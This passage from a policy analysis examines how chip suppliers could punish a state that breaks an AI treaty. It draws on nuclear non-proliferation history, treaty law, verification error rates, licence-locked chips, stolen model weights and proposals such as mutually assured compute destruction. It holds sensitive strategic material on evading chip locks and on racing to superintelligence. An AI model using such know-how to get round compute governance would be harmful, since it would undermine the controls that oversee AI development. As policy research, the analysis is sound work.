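In 2009 the Security Council tried to make withdrawal less attractive to violators. Resolution 1887, printed in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009), affirms that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encourages suppliers to secure the right to demand their goods back if the buyer leaves its safeguards agreement, and urges them to require that safeguards on those goods continue. The two supply conditions are recommendations,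 so they protect only suppliers that write them into their sales agreements.

### India, 1974 to 2008

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the NPT and called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days, and other suppliers gradually tightened their terms. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, says India was isolated from nuclear trade for 34 years, although France, China and Russia each sold it some reactor fuel during that time.

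The penalty badly slowed India's nuclear power industry. The government had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 but had less than 3,000. Indian engineers learned to build reactors based on the Canadian design, but the country mined too little uranium to fuel them. Around 2008, the reactors were producing only about half the electricity they could have.

The weapons programme needed far less uranium. India built a larger research reactor, which began running in 1985 and supplied more plutonium. India tested five more devices in May 1998. The 24-year gap between tests was probably due more to political caution than to any shortage.

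In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from its safeguards rule after the United States lobbied the other members. India had agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, accept inspections of the civilian ones and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. The fuel shortage probably made India more willing to accept inspections, so the penalty may have helped secure that concession, but it didn't change India's decision to have nuclear weapons.

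The United States wanted India as a partner and a customer. A large state that broke an AI treaty might similarly expect its suppliers to want it back one day. Critics of the exemption also warned that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. Renewed chip sales could likewise let a violator use imported chips for civilian work and move its domestically made chips to a secret project.

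### Pakistan's purchases

Pakistan decided to seek a nuclear bomb in 1972, after losing a war to India. It ordered a plant from France to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, but France backed out in 1978 under American pressure. Canada had already stopped supplying Pakistan's only power reactor. These refusals delayed Pakistan's production of plutonium for a bomb by about two decades.

By then Pakistan had found another route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He went home in late 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of firms that made the parts. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Pakistani agents then bought steel tubes, vacuum valves and electronic speed controls from European companies. Many of the sales were legal because export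 control lists covered whole centrifuges but few of their components.

The NSG did not help, because it was inactive from 1978 to 1991. Pakistan could probably make a weapon by the mid-1980s, and it tested several devices in May 1998. Supplier refusals delayed Pakistan by some years and forced it to change methods, but its leaders never gave up the goal of building a weapon.

The United States weakened the penalty too. It cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of the enrichment programme, then resumed it in the early 1980s, when it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It cut the aid again in 1990, after those forces had left. The failure to stop Pakistan also helped Iran, Libya and North Korea, which bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network.

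### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea had little foreign supply to lose. It built its main plutonium-producing reactor at home, using a published British design, and fuelled it with local uranium.

An offer of supplies did more to limit North Korea's nuclear program than any refusal. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor in exchange for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, though North Korea secretly pursued enrichment while it was in place. The deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secret enrichment and the oil shipments stopped.

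North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It claimed to need only one more day's notice, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The International Peace Institute describes North Korea as the only state to have tried to use Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause.

The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. North Korea tested its first device on 9 October that year and five more by 2017. In 2009 the council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (UN Security Council, *Full text of UN Resolution 1874*), but it did not. The promise of supplies had slowed plutonium production for a while. By the time the later bans were imposed, North Korea already had enough plutonium for several bombs, and the bans did not change its choice or the date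 of its first test.

### Iran and the return of UN sanctions

The Security Council banned most sales of sensitive nuclear goods to Iran from 2006. Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges that year to about 19,000 in 2013. Most of these were an old design that Iran had bought from Khan's network, partly because special steel and carbon fibre were in short supply. The bans therefore probably slowed the programme's growth but didn't stop it.

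American and European sanctions on Iranian oil and banks seem to have influenced the government's choice more. In July 2015, Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and ship out most of its enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal.

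The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. American sanctions returned, and Iran lost most of what it had gained by complying. A state that is penalized while complying has little reason to continue, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far from the 90 percent usual for weapons.

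The deal's negotiators had prepared for a breach, however. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, contained a mechanism known as snapback:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the council that another has seriously failed to perform.
2. The council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions relief in place.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return.

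A permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto sanctions. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, it could veto only the continuation of sanctions relief, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran from renewed sanctions by voting no.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that on 19 September four of the 15 Security Council members voted to continue Iran's sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. They include export controls that every UN member has to put back into its national law, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025).

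The penalty had therefore outlasted the deal. The United States had left seven years earlier and Iran had broken most of the limits, but the penalty could still formally be imposed because it was in a Security Council resolution. The power to impose it would soon have expired, on 18 October 2025.

Snapback's legal force didn't prevent political disputes over its use. Iran argued that the three European states had lost the right to use it because they had effectively left the deal, according to IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. The United States faced the same objection in 2020, when it tried to use snapback after leaving the deal and most Security Council members refused to recognise the attempt. Russia and China also rejected the European move, which matters because both can supply nuclear technology.

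Iran responded to the return of UN sanctions by moving to suspend a recent inspection agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). The sanctions had not persuaded Iran to return to the limits on its nuclear programme. Their effect on the programme's speed is impossible to isolate, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's main enrichment sites three months before the sanctions returned.

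### States that gave way

These four governments are a biased sample because each continued its programme after suppliers began to object, and cases where a threat worked are much less well documented.

South Korea and Taiwan are counterexamples. In 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, after the United States threatened its reactor financing and the two countries' wider security relationship. Taiwan stopped its secret nuclear work under American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988, when it also shut down a research reactor. By then it got a large share of its electricity from nuclear plants that ran on American-supplied fuel.

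Both countries depended on Washington for defence as well as fuel, so it's hard to tell how much the supply threat achieved by itself. But their cases suggest that such a threat works best before a programme has produced much, and against a state that needs the supplier for several things. A small country that buys all its AI chips and relies on American protection would be in a similar position, but China would not.

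### How the technologies differ

Chips look easier to deny than nuclear goods based on their supply chains, but the difference looks smaller once we consider what a state can do with supplies it already has.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item | 1 to 3 firms at many steps |
| Building the key machine at home | Pakistan and Iran built centrifuges with imported parts | No state outside the present suppliers makes EUV machines for commercial use |
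| Need for continuing supply | Little, once a state has its own uranium and a working plant | High in a long race, low for a run on existing chips |
| Useful life of the product | Decades for a warhead, with maintenance | Years for a chip, no physical limit for a model |
| Amount needed | About 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 for a first bomb | No known fixed amount |
| Civilian dependence | Mainly electricity and medicine | Potentially most of the economy |

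Belfield gives a figure of up to 59 possible suppliers of nuclear dual-use goods, which are goods that also have non-nuclear uses, such as certain machine tools. With that many sellers, a buyer can keep looking until it finds a careless one. In chipmaking, a single government may be able to stop the trade at a step that only ASML or TSMC can do.

The key machines also differ in how hard they are to copy. A centrifuge is difficult to make, but Pakistan, a fairly poor country with few advanced factories, managed it in under ten years with stolen drawings and foreign parts. An EUV machine needs mirrors, lasers and controls that took several specialised companies decades to develop. Nuclear suppliers try to prevent copying by selling enrichment plants without the design knowledge behind them, but ASML's EUV machines are hard to copy even without such precautions.

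A near-monopoly can still disappear. The United States once expected to dominate the supply of enriched uranium, but NPEC's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* recounts how that monopoly had ended by the 1970s as other countries learned to make their own. Chip suppliers have kept their lead longer than many people expected, but they now face a much richer competitor than Pakistan.

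The quantity needed probably matters most to a government deciding whether to cheat. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The time required is

time = work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year).

Iran's oldest centrifuges each do a little less than one unit a year, so 5,000 of them would need slightly more than a year. The same formula, with chips in place of centrifuges, gives the length of a training run.

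A chip cut-off can still affect a state's AI program after a training run is finished, while a uranium cut-off doesn't affect a bomb that has already been built. A state with enough uranium for one bomb can build it and keep it whatever its rivals do, and even a small arsenal may deter an attack. But a state that finishes a large training run may find a year later that its rivals have a much better model, and it will need more chips to catch up.

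This advantage disappears if some level of AI capability is enough to win outright, because the violator then needs to reach that level only once, much as a nuclear state needs only its first few bombs. Better AI methods could also let the violator reach that level with the chips it already has, whereas the physics of enrichment doesn't change.

### Chips that stay and models that can be copied

A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium, seal it and count it again the next year. Inspectors can also count chips, but a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. At one byte per parameter, the weights of LongCat 2.0, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, would take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

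A supplier that demands the return of an illegal model cannot be confident that it is getting the only copy. A state could hand over the file, let inspectors watch technicians wipe the servers, and keep a duplicate in a safe.

Copying also lets a state skip training, the stage where a cut-off would hurt most. After Khan took the centrifuge designs, Pakistan still needed years to build the machines and enrich uranium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Suppose one copy of a powerful model needs 16 H100s. The small country in the earlier example, left with 200,000 H100-equivalents after a cut-off, could run 12,500 copies at once.

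Suppliers would still have some hold over a country that had stolen a model. It couldn't run many more copies as demand grew, and the stolen model would fall behind newer ones. But each additional bomb needs several more kilograms of plutonium, while a single copy of a model can supply every data centre in the country. After the theft, the number of chips would limit how widely the country could use the model, but not whether it had the model at all.

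The treaty's inspectors would have to protect model weights as well as count chips, because a cut-off can't make up for a theft that has already happened.

### Is it more like an oil embargo?

Some critics of chip controls argue that the nuclear comparison is misleading because almost nobody needs enriched uranium in daily life, while computing, like oil or steel, has military uses but far more civilian ones. They see a cut-off as a kind of economic hostility that governments usually reserve for outcast states, and argue that using it against an ordinary power would make relations worse.

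The objection looks weak when measured by number of chips. Belfield cites a 2024 estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A state cut off from only these could still import processors for phones, cars and washing machines.

The count understates what the state would lose, though. One AI chip can cost as much as a car, and these chips do work that a million cheap ones can't. Banks, hospitals and factories increasingly rely on AI running in large data centres, some of them abroad. If suppliers cut off rented compute without warning, ordinary services could fail the same day. This objection will become stronger as more of the economy depends on AI.

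The nuclear comparison also fits some parts of the cut-off better than others. High-bandwidth memory goes almost entirely into AI chips, so withholding it is fairly close to withholding centrifuge parts. Immersion DUV machines also make chips for phones and other civilian goods, so the effects of banning the machines and their spare parts would spread through the whole economy over several years, much like those of an embargo on an industrial raw material.

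Nuclear penalties also affect civilians. Indian reactors were short of fuel for years, which left households and factories with less electricity. The harm was bearable because nuclear plants supplied only about 3 percent of the country's power. A similar refusal to supply fuel would be far more serious for France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. How much a penalty resembles an embargo therefore depends partly on the state it targets.

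An oil embargo can ground a country's air force within months because the country burns its oil, whereas a violator cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has. However, oil is easier to replace than chips, because many countries sell it and traders can reroute cargoes.

The most worrying part of the comparison is that a state may act sooner if it expects to grow weaker. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, stopped selling to it. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, and its leaders decided to fight before the oil ran low. They attacked Pearl Harbor that December. A violator's chips wouldn't run out as oil does, but its share of the world's compute would shrink every month. Its leaders might conclude that their best chance was to put every chip they had into the breakout immediately.

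## Drafting a cut-off that does not depend on the treaty

After an AI treaty collapses, supplier states can stop selling chips to the violator because their own export laws allow it. Obliging them to stop is harder. A drafter also has to deal with the weeks before the collapse, when the treaty may still require those states to sell.

### Where the duty sits

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) contains the general rules on broken treaties. China is a party. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, although the US government called it the authoritative guide to treaty law in a submission printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

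Article 60 lets states respond to a material breach, which means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run far over the limit would surely qualify. In a treaty with many members, Article 60 permits these responses:

- All the other parties can agree to suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among everyone. The violator has no say, but one friendly government can block the decision.
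- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a treaty against an AI race would probably count too.

So a supplier could often act alone, but not quickly. Article 65 requires it to notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and either side can start conciliation if they haven't reached one after 12 months. In the earlier invented example, the state imports 40 units of chips a year, so it would receive ten more during the three-month wait alone.

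A treaty can replace these rules with its own. One clause could let suppliers stop deliveries on the day a violation is found, and another could cancel orders they had already approved. The second clause matters because, under Article 70, ending a treaty does not affect rights that the parties acquired by carrying it out. A violator would presumably argue that an export licence issued before the treaty ended is one of those rights.

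Article 70 also releases the parties from further obligations when a treaty ends, "unless the treaty otherwise provides". A drafter can therefore add a survival clause, which keeps some duties in force afterwards. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a country leaves. Italy left at the start of 2016, but a British oil company could still bring a claim against it in 2017.

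But that company could go to an arbitration tribunal. If a supplier broke a survival clause by selling chips again, the other suppliers could do little except complain, and some might be hoping to sell too. The clause would be more useful against the violator. China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and a similar complaint would be harder to make if China had agreed in advance that suppliers could refuse to sell.

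A separate agreement among the suppliers, such as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, would not end with the AI treaty. Under Article 55, it would also continue if some members left, unless its own terms said otherwise. The main difficulty is including Taiwan, which China claims and few governments recognise as a state. Taiwan would probably have to make a parallel promise instead of signing. China might also object to a group of American partners agreeing on how to punish it before it had joined the AI treaty.

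The remaining choice is for each supplier to pass a law beforehand that starts the cut-off automatically. The United States had a law like this for nuclear tests, and President Clinton applied it within days when India tested in May 1998. In July, Congress exempted credit for food exports, which American wheat farmers wanted to protect. In October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year. The law started the penalty without a long debate, but Congress could still weaken it afterward.

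A drafter would do best to combine the treaty, a supplier agreement and national laws. The treaty can record the buyer's consent to the cut-off, the supplier agreement can require suppliers to refuse sales, and national laws, including Taiwan's, can put that refusal into effect.

### Who decides that a state has cheated

An inspectorate would know the most about a suspected breach, but its evidence might be weak. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research before anyone can use them. Telling what a chip is doing is especially hard when its owner wants to mislead the inspectors.

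Even a fairly accurate inspectorate would make many false accusations if cheating were rare. Suppose a state has a 5 percent chance of cheating in a given year. Inspectors catch 90 percent of cheats and wrongly accuse an honest state 2 percent of the time. The share of their findings that are correct is then

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 70%.

Three findings in ten would be false. If inspectors wrongly accused honest states 5 percent of the time, about half would be.

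Suppliers could vote on whether to accept a finding. The result depends heavily on how many have to agree. Suppose five suppliers judge the evidence independently and each is right 90 percent of the time.

| Suppliers that must agree | Chance of punishing a real breach | Chance of punishing an innocent state |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| Three | 99% | 0.9% |
| Four | 92% | 0.05% |
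| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

The top row is close to letting each supplier use its own judgement, at least where one country controls a chokepoint. Nobody could veto the penalty, but one mistaken or dishonest government could start it. In the bottom row, any supplier could protect a friend or a good customer by vetoing the penalty. This problem is worse in the MIRI draft, because its council acts by consensus and the accused country may sit on it.

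Requiring three or four votes looks much better, but voting is less safe than the table suggests. Real governments would share intelligence, so one forged document could mislead all five.

Suppliers could also pause deliveries automatically after a finding of a violation and vote on whether to resume them, much as the Iran snapback required a vote to keep sanctions relief. A 60-day pause would delay 6 or 7 units for the state in the example, and suppliers could deliver them later if the state turned out to be innocent. Switching off chips that hospitals and banks were already using would do far more damage, so it should probably require a vote first.

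The suppliers shouldn't wait too long to decide, because under Article 45, a state that knows about a breach but acts as though the treaty were still in force can lose the right to rely on that breach later.

### Keeping stocks small while trade continues

Open trade gives a state more chips to use if it cheats, but the terms of sale can limit how much those chips speed up a breakout. The table applies different terms to the earlier example of a state that imports 80 units over two years and then cheats.

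| How the state got its imported chips | Time to finish the breakout |
|---|---|
| Bought outright, with a third year's supply delivered early | 5.9 months |
| Bought outright, in regular instalments | 6.9 months |
| Bought with 90-day licences | 9.0 months |
| Bought with 30-day licences | 10.0 months |
| Installed abroad and switched off on the first day | 10.5 months, as under an embargo |

The calculation assumes that the state has just renewed every licence when it cheats, and that its other 140 units need no licence.

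Instalments are the easiest of these terms to accept. Suppliers ship only what the buyer can install in the next month or quarter, so the buyer never builds up a large reserve. Without that reserve, the buyer is not protected if an earthquake in Taiwan or a shipping crisis interrupts supply, and it may have to negotiate more often. Instalments do not affect chips already in use.

A chip that needs a periodic licence stops working properly if its owner can't get a new one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that someone can deliver the licence on a physical device, so licensing works even in a data centre with no internet connection.

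*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes using firmware, the basic software built into a chip, to enforce licences. Whenever the chip started up or used up its allowance, it would check its own memory for a valid, unused licence. The aim was a design that a chipmaker could deploy within a year, ideally by updating chips it had already sold. The chip could store several licences to avoid interruptions, but each spare licence would give a violator more computing after the cut-off.

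A government would try to forge licences or break the lock. In the example, if its engineers had secretly unlocked half the imported chips, 30-day licences would leave a breakout time of about 8 months instead of 10. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger design, in which a secure processor supervises the chip inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with the case. They think engineers could develop and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

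Licences could seriously harm the buyer, because a foreign government could use them to shut down ordinary services, or threaten to during a quarrel over tariffs. China is already suspicious of foreign control over chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any.

Suppliers could reduce the risk of abuse by sharing control of the licences. With a cryptographic method called a threshold signature, five governments could each hold part of a key, and any two could renew a licence. The chips would stop only if at least four governments refused, so no single government could blackmail the buyer.

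The agreement would also have to name someone to issue licences after the treaty's agency closed. Otherwise, if the treaty collapsed, chips would stop working in every country that had complied with it.

Data centres abroad give the buyer even less control. The host can cut the power, and the buyer's own workers and suppliers lose much of the business. A state that expected fair treatment might accept this for some of its chips, especially if they were cheaper or it could choose the host. A state that feared abuse would rather have fewer chips and keep them at home, and China already produces enough chips domestically to make that choice.

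### How supply resumes

If a violator expects the cut-off to last forever, it has little reason to stop. But generous terms for restoring supplies would encourage states to try cheating and apologise if inspectors caught them.

Gan's game gives a rough idea of how generous suppliers can be. In it, complying is worth 2.5, a successful breakout 3.2, and a race under a cut-off 0.4 if the violator's share of control halves. To extend the model, let E be the value to the violator of stopping and having supplies restored. To deter the state, the chance of timely detection must then be at least 0.7 ÷ (3.2 − E).

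| Value of stopping after being caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4, the same as racing under the cut-off | 25% |
| 1.0, the same as racing with no cut-off | 32% |
| 1.5 | 41% |
| 2.0 | 58% |
| 2.5, full supply at once | 100% |

The violator stops if E is above 0.4, but if E is above 1.0, the threat deters less than having no cut-off at all. Suppliers should therefore restore chip supplies slowly and only in part. They will find this hard to arrange, since companies will want to make up for lost sales as soon as the violator gives way.

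Supplies to a violator could resume with rented chips, which a supplier can switch off again the same day, followed by licensed chips sold in small instalments, and then spare parts. New chipmaking machines should come last, because a violator that cheated again could keep using them for years.

Suppliers should resume sales only after the violator meets conditions that inspectors can check. It could shut down the illegal site, readmit inspectors and account for the chips it bought or made in the meantime. It can't prove that it has deleted every copy of an illegal model, so suppliers might also wait until compliant countries have models at least as good.

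The American law on chemical weapons sanctions has an exit of this kind. After at least a year, the president can lift the sanctions by certifying that the government has given reliable assurances, is not preparing to use the weapons again, accepts inspections and is compensating the victims. The United States imposed these sanctions on Russia in 2018, after a nerve-agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, but Russia denied responsibility and has not met the conditions. Clear conditions for ending a cut-off therefore help only if the violator wants the supplies enough to admit what it did.

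Ending the cut-off should probably require a vote by the same parties that imposed it, with the same majority. If every supplier had to consent, any one of them could prolong it for unrelated reasons, and if it expired automatically, a violator could wait for it to end.

Members could also return to the treaty more easily if they suspended it than if they ended it. They wouldn't have to ratify a new agreement, and Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to a suspended treaty to avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption.

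### Plan A and the destruction of compute

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would destroy chips if the deal failed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan's release on 9 July 2026. The group's own announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

While the deal lasted, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips. Astral Codex Ten says the two governments would tell chip companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to the factories. But joint control would end if the two countries fell out, and by then both would have far more compute than when they signed.

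The plan's answer is what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began, returning both to roughly the amount of compute they had before. Kokotajlo described two ways of doing this to 80,000 Hours, and would use both:

- New chips need a regular code from the rival country. American chips stop if China stops sending the code, and Chinese chips stop if the United States does.
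- Each country builds its new data centres near its rival, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal fails, the rival can seize them. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips first, which gives the same result.

The codes resemble the licences described above, but each side can use them against the other. Building the data centres abroad is a safeguard in case someone hacks the codes. Kokotajlo thinks seizing a data centre in Mongolia would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one outside Washington.

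Forethought objects that all this new compute makes a failed deal more dangerous than no deal, because it could shorten the final race to superintelligence from a year to weeks or even a day. The plan is safe only if destroying the compute works. Even a few days' delay in detecting a violation or destroying the compute could be too long, because by then the violator might have reached superintelligence, disabled the codes or prepared troops to defend its data centres. It could also copy its best model and research out of the data centres before they were destroyed.

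Forethought worries most about whether any country would choose to punish a violator. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it would discourage them from punishing the violator, since a country that did so would lose its own data centres too.

China would have an extra reason to hesitate. Both countries would keep their older chips in storage, out of reach. By 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much after the destruction. Forethought adds that the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, or the violator could quickly rebuild. That could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

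Kokotajlo replied on the podcast that the large losses are deliberate. He said governments should destroy each other's compute only to prevent something they fear even more, not over a trade dispute. He accepted that they might be too afraid to act if a violation seemed probably safe, but thought that even this would be better than today's race.

A critical essay also called *AI 2040* points out that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before destruction. It also argues that the signal might not be clear enough. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a training run was dangerous. A project member replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better structure.

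A cut-off could fill part of this gap. Suppliers could pause deliveries after a doubtful finding, let some licences lapse if the evidence grew stronger, and leave destruction for a breakout already under way. The early steps would not ruin the economy of the country imposing them, so its threats would be easier to believe. But these steps would be much weaker against a breakout that needed only days.

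Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of compute while letting software improve slowly. If the deal then failed, a country would have to build more data centres before it could race at full speed. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that some safety methods might need ten times as much compute. Forethought replies, in effect, that governments could always add chips later, while persuading them to destroy valuable ones would be very hard.

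### Dismantling chip production

The AI researcher David Krueger would eliminate the stock of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay above the market price for chips that owners handed in. They might also monitor people with specialised experience to make sure none of them were building a secret factory. Krueger thinks consumers would give up little apart from AI, since phones and laptops haven't improved much in recent years.

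*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that stopping AI chip production would be simple, because inspectors would need to watch only a few key suppliers. Factories could keep making chips for phones if inspectors checked that none were for AI.

Unlike a cut-off, dismantling would leave no one with a large stock of chips to race with after a treaty collapsed, and everyone would need years to rebuild. The suppliers wouldn't have to agree on who had cheated. The original owners of the technology would probably rebuild fastest, though, so China might see the plan as a lasting American advantage. China would also have to close its own factories, after decades of trying to become self-sufficient.

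A small hidden stock of chips would also become more valuable if a treaty destroyed all known chips. Kokotajlo objects that under a complete shutdown a covert project could eventually overtake everyone else, whereas under Plan A the open projects can speed up enough to stay ahead. A treaty that destroyed the chips would therefore need better inspections than one that let countries keep them. The threat of a cut-off would hardly help, because there would be no chip trade to stop.

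Krueger regards the United States as the main obstacle, since it has the most to give up. The proposal also gets harder to carry out each year as more countries acquire chips and learn to make them.

### Binding the United States

A reciprocal cut-off would need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to act against the United States, their protector and largest customer. They could start with a more modest promise to keep supplying any country that has complied, even if the US government tells them to stop.

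That promise alone would remove much of the advantage of cheating. In the earlier extension of Gan's game, deterring a supplier that can embargo its rival takes a 44 percent chance of detection. If the supplier's allies kept selling to the rival, so that both sides had an equal share of control in a race, the required chance would fall to 32 percent. If the allies also cut off the United States and halved its share, the required chance would fall to 25 percent, the same as the chance needed to deter China.

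American law is an obstacle because the United States claims authority over nearly all advanced chipmaking equipment, wherever it is made. The treaty could require Congress to exempt sales to compliant countries, but a later Congress could repeal the exemption. Allied governments could order their companies to ignore American rules. The European Union tried this in 2018, after the United States restored sanctions on Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more.

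The allies could store American spare parts and train their own engineers to service American machines, which would let them hold out longer if Washington withdrew its technicians. These preparations wouldn't replace American troops, and the United States could press each ally separately until one gave in.

In a separate piece on middle powers, Forethought suggests that these countries could seek access to the best American AI by threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. It acknowledges that this is far outside current politics. It also warns that the United States might break such a bargain once it had superintelligence and no longer needed its allies, and suggests that the middle powers might demand kill switches on American data centres.

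Licences would be the most direct way to do this. TSMC could build the same lock into chips for American and Chinese buyers, with the added rule that no state may hold part of the key to chips on its own territory. American companies design most of the chips and write their firmware, so foreign engineers would have to inspect the designs and the firmware. The United States would still have its large stock of older, unlocked chips. Unless it agreed to retire them or fit them with locks, other countries could restrain only the chips it added later.
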